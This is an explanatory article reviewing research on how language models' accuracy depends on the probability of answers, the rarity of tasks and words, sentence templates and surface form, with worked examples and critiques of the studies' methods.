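The correct answers came from three sets of 100 sentences. The first set contained ordinary sentences from a news site. For the second, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, keeping the grammar intact. For the third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, leaving only the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

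GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference came from the decoded answers. Poor spelling is also unlikely to be the cause, because both models could spell more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words.

GPT-4 must have been using the cipher to get even 13% right, since nobody could guess a shuffled sentence. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong if it had a single wrong word, and GPT-4's rot-13 answers differed from the correct ones by an average of only 3.4 letter changes.

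Shuffled sentences are unusual in many ways, so McCoy and colleagues also ran a more precise test. They replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similarly spelled word that made little sense there. If models favour probable text, they should undo the change, and both models did this more often than they produced the correct sentence. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others". These errors are stronger evidence than the overall drop in accuracy, because the researchers had predicted this particular kind of mistake.

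The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five tasks. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay".

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
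| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The largest drop, in the fourth row, is the hardest to interpret because the question and answer in that task share nearly all their words, so an improbable answer also means an improbable question. Further tests suggested that the answer's probability mattered more. The drop was smallest for joining letters, where even the improbable answers were real words.

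The effect also appears with numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A list of 29 letters is no harder to count than a list of 30, but people write the number 30 more often.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in every combination of model and task except two: Gemini could not decode any of the ciphers, and Claude 3 was about equally good at forming common and rare words from initial letters.

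### The Bayesian account

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, which shows how to combine new evidence with what was already likely:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the input, which here is the encoded message. The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the input. The second is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text, without considering the message. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

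In a shift cipher, the prior should make no difference, because the fit is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. But a neural network learns the cipher imperfectly and assigns some probability to wrong answers, so the prior helps determine which answer it gives.

Suppose a message ends in "bjy", which is rot-13 for "owl", and the rest of the sentence is about building a bridge. The model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but in ordinary English "a bridge of their own" is 20 times as probable as "a bridge of their owl". Multiplying the two factors gives 9 × 1 = 9 for "owl" and 1 × 20 = 20 for "own", so the model favours the wrong answer.

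The next table uses invented figures to illustrate how the result changes with the model's knowledge of the cipher and with the prior.

| Fit, right to wrong | Prior, right to wrong | Combined | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 99 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 99 to 20 | 83% |
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

In the second and fourth rows, the model has learned the cipher equally well, and it gets one answer right and the other wrong only because the priors differ. A failure on an improbable sentence therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about the procedure. In the first row, the letters provide no information, so the prior alone determines the answer.

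GPT-4's mistakes on unfamiliar shifts resemble that first row. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Famous quotations are among the most probable long sequences of words, so a model that can extract little from the encoded text could easily produce one.

A general preference for common text does not explain every mistake. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so that preference would not produce this error. The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, and related words appeared in the answer.

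The rule describes the problem that a text predictor has to solve. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate the two factors separately, and a network could behave as the rule predicts without following it step by step. They also point out that any system that models the probability of text would probably show the same bias, whether or not it learned by predicting the next word.

The prior acts as a shortcut when the input alone determines the answer. Most messages that people encode are sensible sentences, so favouring a sensible sentence usually gives the correct decoding. The same preference is useful when the input is unreliable. If a message contains a typing error, the more probable reading is usually the one the writer meant.

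### How common the task is

How often people perform a task is separate from how probable its answer is. To measure the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues encoded the same 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The most common shifts in a large collection of web text were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13.

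GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on all other shifts. A shift of 2 requires no more skill than a shift of 1 or 3, yet GPT-4 scored only 2% on it. GPT-4 had evidently not learned a general method for counting back by any shift without writing out the steps.

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare variants of them. It scored 33% when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but 0% when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It scored 76% at joining the first letters of words and 3% at joining the second letters.

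Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting words alphabetically but 32% when sorting them in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

The Bayesian account connects the two effects. A model that has been trained on few examples of a task has less information about which answers fit, so the prior has more influence. But a rare task can also be hard because the model has had little training on it, without any misleading cue, so a low score on a rare shift is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the change from "owl" to "own".

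Frequency did not explain all of the results. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so its method seems to have been more general, although its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

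In these experiments, the models mostly had to answer straight away. When the researchers had GPT-4 work through shift ciphers in steps, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and probable answers. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for models, not that they are impossible. They did not give people the same tests, but they suspect that people would be less sensitive to probability because a person can apply one explicit method to every shift. However, other research shows that people also read probable sentences more easily.

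### Models trained to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which should help it with procedures like these. OpenAI released a preview of o1, one of the first such models, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on o1.

On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its gap of 45 points was larger than GPT-4's gap of 38. The probability of the answer also affected accuracy on the other three tasks in this part of the study (Pig Latin, reversing lists and swapping articles).

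OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it used. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The extra tokens suggest that these cases were harder for o1, but not necessarily that it took a shortcut, since a system that reasoned properly might also spend longer checking a strange answer. The lower accuracy on improbable answers is better evidence that an answer's probability still influenced the result.

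Task rarity affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference. McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder to check. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were probable, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the answers were improbable.

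When forming words from the first letters of the items in a list, o1 scored 100%. It scored 99.9% with the second letters but needed far more tokens. Accuracy alone would have made the two tasks look equally easy.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect a reasoning model. It could influence which words the model writes as it reasons, or it could make the model more likely to choose a line of reasoning whose result looks plausible. They could not test either explanation because they could not see o1's reasoning.

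Later models have also had trouble with rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating task instructions. The method improved accuracy more on rare shifts than on common ones, and it also helped some weaker reasoning models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting. The new instructions may have helped because they explained what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, part of the problem with rare shifts was a missing step in the procedure. The experiment did not separate probable from improbable answers, so it doesn't show how much an answer's probability affected those models. The o1 results are also too old to show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

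A model that can run computer code can also avoid the problem by using a short program, which shifts every letter by the same rule whatever sentence results. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it used code.

### Rare words in the question

In the results so far, the improbable text was in the answer. On the Bayesian account, an improbable question should cause fewer problems, because a model can often apply what it has learned to new inputs. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the question had little or no effect on most tasks. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% when encoding improbable ones. The effect was large only when models had to give the birthdays of public figures, where the answer depends on having seen that person's name and birthday in training.

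Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, report a more general effect. They propose that if two questions mean the same, models will do better on the one with the more common words. Their measure of a sentence's frequency is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

sfreq(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here K is the number of words in sentence x, and each f is the frequency of one word in a general collection of text. Suppose three words occur 1,000, 100 and 10 times per million. Their product is 1,000,000, so the score is its cube root, 100. Replacing the last word with a synonym that occurs 0.01 times per million reduces the product to 1,000 and the score to 10, so one very rare word can lower the score tenfold. The formula ignores word order.

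The researchers took the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each in common words and ten in rare words. For each problem, they picked the versions with the highest and lowest frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared these two with the original. The researchers kept only the 738 problems for which all three annotators were sure that the meaning was the same.

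DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.55% of the problems when they were phrased in rare words and 71.54% when they were phrased in common words. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 80.49% to 88.75%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 60.70% to 68.70%. According to Lu and colleagues, the models also solved the common version of every problem they had solved in the rare version.

Larger models were no less sensitive to the wording than smaller ones. Among seven versions of Qwen2.5, the gap was 5.2 points for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) and 7.6 points for the largest (72 billion). The gap was smaller on questions that require common sense, about 2 points for each of the three models tested.

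Word frequency may not be the only cause, because the rare versions were probably also less clear. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use "less common, more complex words" for the rare versions and "more common, simpler words" for the common ones. The common versions averaged 4.4 and the rare ones 6.4 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates a text's US school grade from its word and sentence length. The rare versions also had slightly more complex sentence structures.

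Lu and colleagues compared groups that differed in complexity by two school grades. They argue that frequency and complexity are different things, since the two correlated only weakly across the sentences, but a weak correlation doesn't remove the difference between the groups. The annotators' check doesn't remove it either, because the annotators saw the original next to both paraphrases. They could agree on the meaning of a phrase that would have puzzled someone who saw only the rare version.

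In one of the paper's translation examples, the original sentence is about feral children who may have suffered "severe child abuse or trauma". The rare version begins "Untamed children may have undergone intense child exploitation or mental harm". Exploitation is not quite the same as abuse, and many readers would find the new sentence odd. If mathematics problems changed in similar ways, people might also solve fewer of them. Giving people both versions would help to separate the effect of these changes from the effect of word frequency. If people solved both equally well, the models' difficulty would be more likely to come from word frequency.

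Sentence structure alone doesn't explain the advantage of common words in translation. Among 144 pairs with equally complex sentence structures, translations of the common versions scored 20.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and translations of the rare versions scored 16.0. But the human translation was of the original sentence, so a translation that faithfully reproduced odd wording would score lower.

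Training on common wording gave less consistent results. The researchers trained a Qwen model to translate into four languages, and the common versions led to higher BLEU scores than the rare ones for two languages and lower scores for the other two. Presenting the common versions in order from rarest to most common gave the best scores for all four. For now, rewriting a confusing question in plainer words is sensible, but these experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from frequency.

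### Grammar with rare words

A sentence of rare words is bound to have a low probability even if it is grammatical, and a sentence about an unlikely event may have one too. A low probability therefore does not show whether the model has lost track of the grammar. Ku and colleagues draw on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, behaviour on a particular occasion.

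For this reason, researchers usually test grammar with minimal pairs. A model might give "Victoria finds this book" a log-probability of −30 and the ungrammatical "Victoria finds these book" −34. With rarer words, both sentences might be much less probable, at −55 and −59, but the grammatical one would still score 4 points higher. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated, which supports comparing within pairs.

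In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) used this method to study rare words. For each of the 67 types of grammatical contrast in BLiMP, a standard test, they generated 1,000 new pairs at three levels of word frequency. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the most common group occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words. Those in the rarest group occur between about once in 6 million words and once in 60 million. They tested seven pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

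As the words became rarer, the probability of the grammatical sentences fell steadily in every model. The average log-probability per word dropped by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. But the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B went from 78.1% to 77.5%, and Gemma-4-31B, which had the largest drop, went from 78.6% to 76.0%. The average difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair fell only slightly, from 2.70 to 2.62.

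Familiar word combinations helped the models a little, but the models could not have relied mainly on remembering them. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The collection lacked 17.7% of the pairs from sentences with common words and 86.3% of those from sentences with the rarest words, yet the models' average accuracy in preferring grammatical sentences was only 1.5 points lower with the rarest words.

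The average drop was small, but accuracy fell sharply on some contrasts. These drops were clearest when the researchers asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". With the rarest words, average accuracy on one test of passive sentences fell by 15.1 points, from 91.4%. One example pairs "Splicers weren't readjusted", which is grammatical, with "Splicers weren't flounced", which is not. To tell them apart, a model has to know how passives work and also that people can readjust something but cannot flounce something.

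Accuracy fell even further, by 17.9 points, on a contrast that depends on what "herself" can refer to. In one pair, the acceptable sentence is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", and the unacceptable one swaps "songster" and "bhikkhuni". Choosing correctly requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun and assuming that a songster is a man. Accuracy fell much less on contrasts that depend on the form of a word. With "these dealerships" and "this dealerships", the plural ending shows which is correct, even to a reader who has never seen the word.

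Rare words sometimes improved accuracy. In a test where the verb had to agree with its subject despite a distracting noun nearby, accuracy was 5 points higher with rare words. White and Arase suggest that common words carry misleading associations, and that with rare words the model relies on grammatical endings instead.

People also had trouble with the rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the 67 types, including eight on which the models' performance had declined. On those eight, the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with the rarest. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. On the types where the models were stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed at about 98%.

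Some of the models' apparent decline therefore came from confusing test sentences. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, the decline on the eight types shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. The remaining loss is consistent with models having learned less about how particular rare words behave, and doesn't suggest a general loss of grammar.

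How a model is tested can matter more than how rare the words are. When White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in only 58.9% of pairs, against 77.4% for the version without instruction tuning. When they asked about acceptability instead, the tuned version scored 88.3% and the untuned one 81.1%. From sentence probabilities alone, it would have seemed that instruction tuning had damaged the model's knowledge of grammar.

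## Sentence patterns that stand in for the question

On the HANS test, BERT mostly relied on the words two sentences shared and ignored their arrangement. A model can also do the opposite, recognising a question by its grammatical pattern and giving too little weight to the words.

"Where is Paris located?" and "When was Rome founded?" ask for different things, but both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template if it recurs in many sentences. Models also repeat templates in their own writing, but this study examined the effect of templates in questions.

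A template becomes a cue when one subject area uses it far more than others do. Shaib and colleagues call it spuriously predictive of a subject area if

P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

The left side is the template's share of sentences in that subject area, and the right side is its share of the whole data set. Suppose 20% of geography questions follow the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" but only 1% of all questions do. A model that recognised the pattern could guess that a question was about geography, and the name "Paris" would then be enough to suggest "France". This shortcut fails when a question with the same pattern is about Parisian food.

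### A training set with the link built in

To test whether models would learn such a link, Shaib and colleagues built a data set in which the link was perfect. They took facts from T-REx, a collection derived from Wikipedia, in which each fact pairs a subject with an object, such as Paris with France. Their training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. It covered 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre, and each relation had one template that no other relation used.

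The wording was deliberately vague. Every sentence indicated only that the subject and object were connected in some way, because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed the relation.

They then gave three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, further training on these sentences and had the models complete new ones. The test used five versions of each sentence:

| Version | What changes | Example for the country relation |
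|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Words of similar meaning, same template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Words of opposite meaning, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
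| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

The researchers also put each subject into sentences written for another relation. For example, they put a place into the sentence for genre, which contains the words "an established relationship", and still counted only the country as correct. The next table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models.

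| Model | Template from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Own area | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| | Another area | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | Own area | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| | Another area | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | Own area | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
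| | Another area | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the largest model scored 0.94 when the template came from the fact's own subject area and 0.40 when it came from another area. This drop was no smaller than the smallest model's. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning showed drops of about the same size, so neither a larger model nor instruction tuning prevented the models from learning the link.

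### Antonyms and nonsense

The antonym scores in the table are the most revealing. A model could do well on the exact and synonym versions by understanding the sentences or by recognizing their template, so high scores there don't show which cue it used. But if the model relied on meaning, reversing the meaning should change its answers. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on both the synonym and antonym versions, which have opposite meanings but the same template.

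At least one of the antonym sentences does not fully reverse the original meaning, because "lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative. Something that lacks detachment is connected, so a model could interpret the sentence correctly and still answer "France". Other antonym sentences do reverse the meaning, such as one containing "rarely connects to". The example in the table also keeps the words "is", "to", "a" and "with", so a model could recognise the sentence by those words without tracking the parts of speech.

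The disfluent version is a stricter test of the pattern because it replaces nearly all of these small words too. The study's best-known example is a disfluent question. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template as "Where is Paris located?". Zewe adds in an MIT News article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that models often still gave the correct answer to questions that were "complete nonsense".

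The scores don't support that description. On disfluent sentences, the three models were right only 13% to 27% of the time, and the versions without instruction tuning were right 7% to 28% of the time. All three models in the table also did slightly worse on nonsense in the fact's own template than on nonsense in another area's template. If the template had prompted the correct answers, they should have done better with the fact's own template. The name "Paris" more likely prompted the answer "France", which is a reasonable guess at what a garbled question about Paris was asking for.

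The paraphrases change the template but keep words that signal the relation, such as "fundamental association". The largest model still scored 0.84 on them, against 0.53 for the smallest. The largest model therefore seems to have recognised the relation from several features of the sentence, including particular words, without needing all of them.

The vague wording also limits what the experiment can prove. Every sentence referred to an unnamed connection, so a model could only use the sentence's form to work out which fact to supply. During training, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" in effect meant "is in the country of", and learning this was the intended task.

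Some of the answers counted as errors make sense in this light. One test item used the template for "instance of", the relation that gives a thing's type, to link Catalonia with "its corresponding ___". OLMo-2 answered "province", which fits the question this template stood for in training, but the researchers scored it as wrong because they expected "Spain".

The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat a sentence pattern as a sign of its subject area, and keep doing so when the main words change. It doesn't show that the pattern would override a clearly worded question, such as one that asks directly for the local food.

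### Memorised pairs

A simpler explanation for many of the correct answers is that the models had memorised the pairs. OLMo-2 had already been pretrained on three trillion tokens, and a model that strongly associates Paris with France might output "France" after almost any sentence that mentions Paris.

Shaib and colleagues reply that a model relying only on memorised pairs would score equally high with any template, across all five versions and both subject areas. OLMo-2's scores fell by about half when the template came from another area, so memorised pairs can't be the whole explanation.

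They may still be a large part of it, because the models found the expected object about 40% to 50% of the time with the wrong template. Memory is necessary in any case, because no sentence pattern could reveal that Langarud County is in Iran, one of the facts in the test. The pattern could only influence which remembered fact about the county the model gave.

### Models already trained

Outsiders usually can't count the templates in a commercial model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues devised a test for finished models. They took instructions from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that presents each task in a fixed set of phrasings, and tried every phrasing on each input. For each input, they treated the phrasings that led to a correct answer as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. They left out inputs that the model got right with every phrasing. Then they rewrote each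 phrasing in the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions and compared the two groups.

The table gives in-domain scores followed by cross-domain scores for two tasks. Sentiment140 involves classifying a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and E-SNLI uses the three inference labels of SNLI. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on either task because each has three labels.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
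|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Sentiment140 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
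| GPT-4o-mini, E-SNLI | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

Synonym scores fell for OLMo-2 and both GPT-4o models on both tasks. But Llama-4-Maverick's scores on E-SNLI hardly changed. On tweets, GPT-4o's disfluent score stayed at 0.50 and GPT-4o-mini's rose. Results were also mixed on two further tasks, summarising news and judging common sense. Synonym scores fell by 0.16 to 0.43 for the three models tested, but GPT-4o-mini's antonym score on news summaries rose from 0.47 to 0.70.

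Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's steady scores as a sign of memorisation. The model may instead have worked out the task from the rest of the prompt. The text to classify was the same in every version, and two sentences followed by a choice of inference labels leave little doubt about the task.

The drops in the synonym column are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers sorted the phrasings by whether the model succeeded or failed on them. A phrasing might confuse a model because it is unclear, and a version with synonyms would probably be just as unclear. That would lower the second score even if the model had never linked any template to a subject area. The researchers also left out the inputs that a model always got right, which removed the cases in which phrasing made no difference.

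The antonym and disfluent scores are again more useful. By the study's criteria, a model that relies on templates should score high on both in-domain and much lower cross-domain. OLMo-2, the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks, had in-domain scores on tweets of 0.46 for antonyms and 0.15 for disfluent prompts. This looks more like the profile Shaib and colleagues assign to a model that relies on particular words. GPT-4o fits the template profile better on E-SNLI, where it scored 0.89 on both versions in-domain and about 0.15 lower cross-domain. Strangely, though, it scored twice as high with nonsense instructions as with synonyms.

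Some of the results may also come from very few prompts. Llama's in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. If the samples were that small, one or two answers could account for several of the differences.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. They also report that the link between sentence patterns and subject areas can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

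They recommend training data with more varied sentence patterns within each subject area, but they did not test this. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal judgement, takes a similar precaution. It found that models could still exploit phrase patterns in its questions, so it uses two phrasings and balances them across the causal structures so that neither favours one answer.

### Mathematics problems in unfamiliar phrasing

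A sentence pattern could also mislead a model about how to solve a problem. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) suggest that models treat problems with similar grammar as similar. On this view, a model may know the arithmetic a problem requires but choose the wrong method because the phrasing is unfamiliar.

They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of school problems. For each problem a model failed, they looked for the one with the most similar grammatical structure among those it had solved. They then had a Llama model rewrite the failed problem in that structure without changing its meaning, and asked the first model again. The last sentence of one original began, "If each of them brought 4 slices of pizza, how many slices", and the new version split it into a statement and a question.

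The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school math problems that Lu and colleagues also used. The last column gives the share of failed problems that the model solved after the rewrite.

| Model | Solved at first | Solved in either wording | Failed problems recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 22% |
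| Llama-8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 28% |

On the other three sets, the gains ranged from 0.5 points (two problems) to 15.5 points. Even on GSM8K, most failed problems stayed unsolved, so unfamiliar phrasing could explain at most a minority of these models' errors.

The true share may be smaller. Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems that a model had failed, so the score could not go down. Any small change of wording might correct some answers and introduce errors in others, but this design counts only the corrections. A fairer test would also rewrite the problems the model had solved, and include rewrites that did not copy a familiar structure.

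The rewrites sometimes made the problems easier in other ways. One problem described a birthday trip to a circus at length before giving the ticket price, and the rewrite left out most of the story. A person checked ten pairs and judged that all ten kept their meaning, but these were all cases in which the rewrite had worked. In one of them, "three boxes full of pencils" became "three boxes of pencils", although the solution depends on how many pencils a full box holds.

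Williamson and colleagues also measured whether the failed problems had more complicated grammar. Their score draws on a theory of how hard sentences are for people to process:

score = (I / D) + (S / n) + D

D is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, which is 5 for "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday". I is the number of these words between each word and the word it depends on, such as "12" between "brushes" and "horses". S is the largest number of grammatical expectations a reader has to keep open at once, and n is the length of the problem.

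On GSM8K, solved problems averaged 22 to 24 on this score and failed problems 25 to 29, depending on the model. The difference was reliable for all five models on GSM8K but for only one on MultiArith, a set of simply worded arithmetic problems. The score measures length as well as grammar, because its last term is a word count, so a long problem in simple sentences scores higher than a short one. Long problems also often need more steps, which would make them harder in any phrasing.

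### Rewording in newer models

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true and measured how often rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one. They used 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the standard wording. At least one equivalent wording led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9%. When the researchers asked Haiku each question eight times, nearly all of its errors recurred, so they were not random.

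Models also differed in which changes in wording led to errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 16.7% of the statements that swapped the sides of a comparison, as in "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", while GPT-4o got all of them right. GPT-4o was wrong more often than Sonnet when a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". If these wordings were simply harder to understand, the two models should have made errors on the same ones.

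Thomas and Thomas also found that machine rewording is unreliable. GPT-4o wrote their paraphrases, and seven of 15 sampled paraphrases that changed the connecting words were no longer equivalent to the original. Some had turned a one-way statement into "if and only if". Thomas and Thomas excluded faulty paraphrases from the comparison above, whereas Williamson and colleagues had checked only ten of their more than 1,800 successful rewrites.

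Most of the models had to reply "TRUE" or "FALSE" immediately, which probably made them more sensitive to wording. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 1,000 school problems step by step and lost only 1.3 points when the names or numbers changed. That test did not change the sentence structure, so the two results are not directly comparable. Models that wrote out their steps were still sensitive to wording in *FormInv*. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 went wrong on 10.0% and 18.4% of the theorems they knew, though they were the most consistent of the nine models on a harder set.

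Further training can greatly reduce the problem. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems and gave models 16 attempts at each. They counted a problem as fragile if a model solved at least one paraphrase but never solved another. For Qwen3-4B, the fragile share fell from 51% after pretraining to 6% in the released model, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 40% to 3%. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved less, from 77% to 56%. The reinforcement learning in its training did no better than training on worked solutions.

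Part of this improvement comes from better mathematical ability. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of attempts, whatever the wording. Its chance of failing all 16 attempts at a given paraphrase is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. With three paraphrases, about 46% of such problems would count as fragile even though the wording made no difference. As a model becomes more accurate, these accidental failures disappear along with any real sensitivity to phrasing.

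In *Magenta* (2026), a language model rephrased all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B scored 90.0% on the original problems and 86.7% on the rephrased ones, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-parameter version dropped from 80% to 70%, a difference of three. When the same models worked with a system that checks mathematical reasoning in the proof checker Lean, each solved every problem in both wordings.

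## Capital letters, punctuation and typing errors

Changing a question's capital letters, punctuation or spacing leaves the same words in the same order. It rarely affects how a person would answer, but it can affect a model's answer.

### Why form reaches the model

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer replaces each token with a number. "paris", "Paris" and "PARIS" can all get different numbers. Case can also change how many tokens a word has. In Llama 3, "running" is one token, "RUNNING" is two ("RUN" and "NING") and "RuNnInG" is five. The numbers don't show that these are the same word, so the model must learn the connection from the texts in which they appear.

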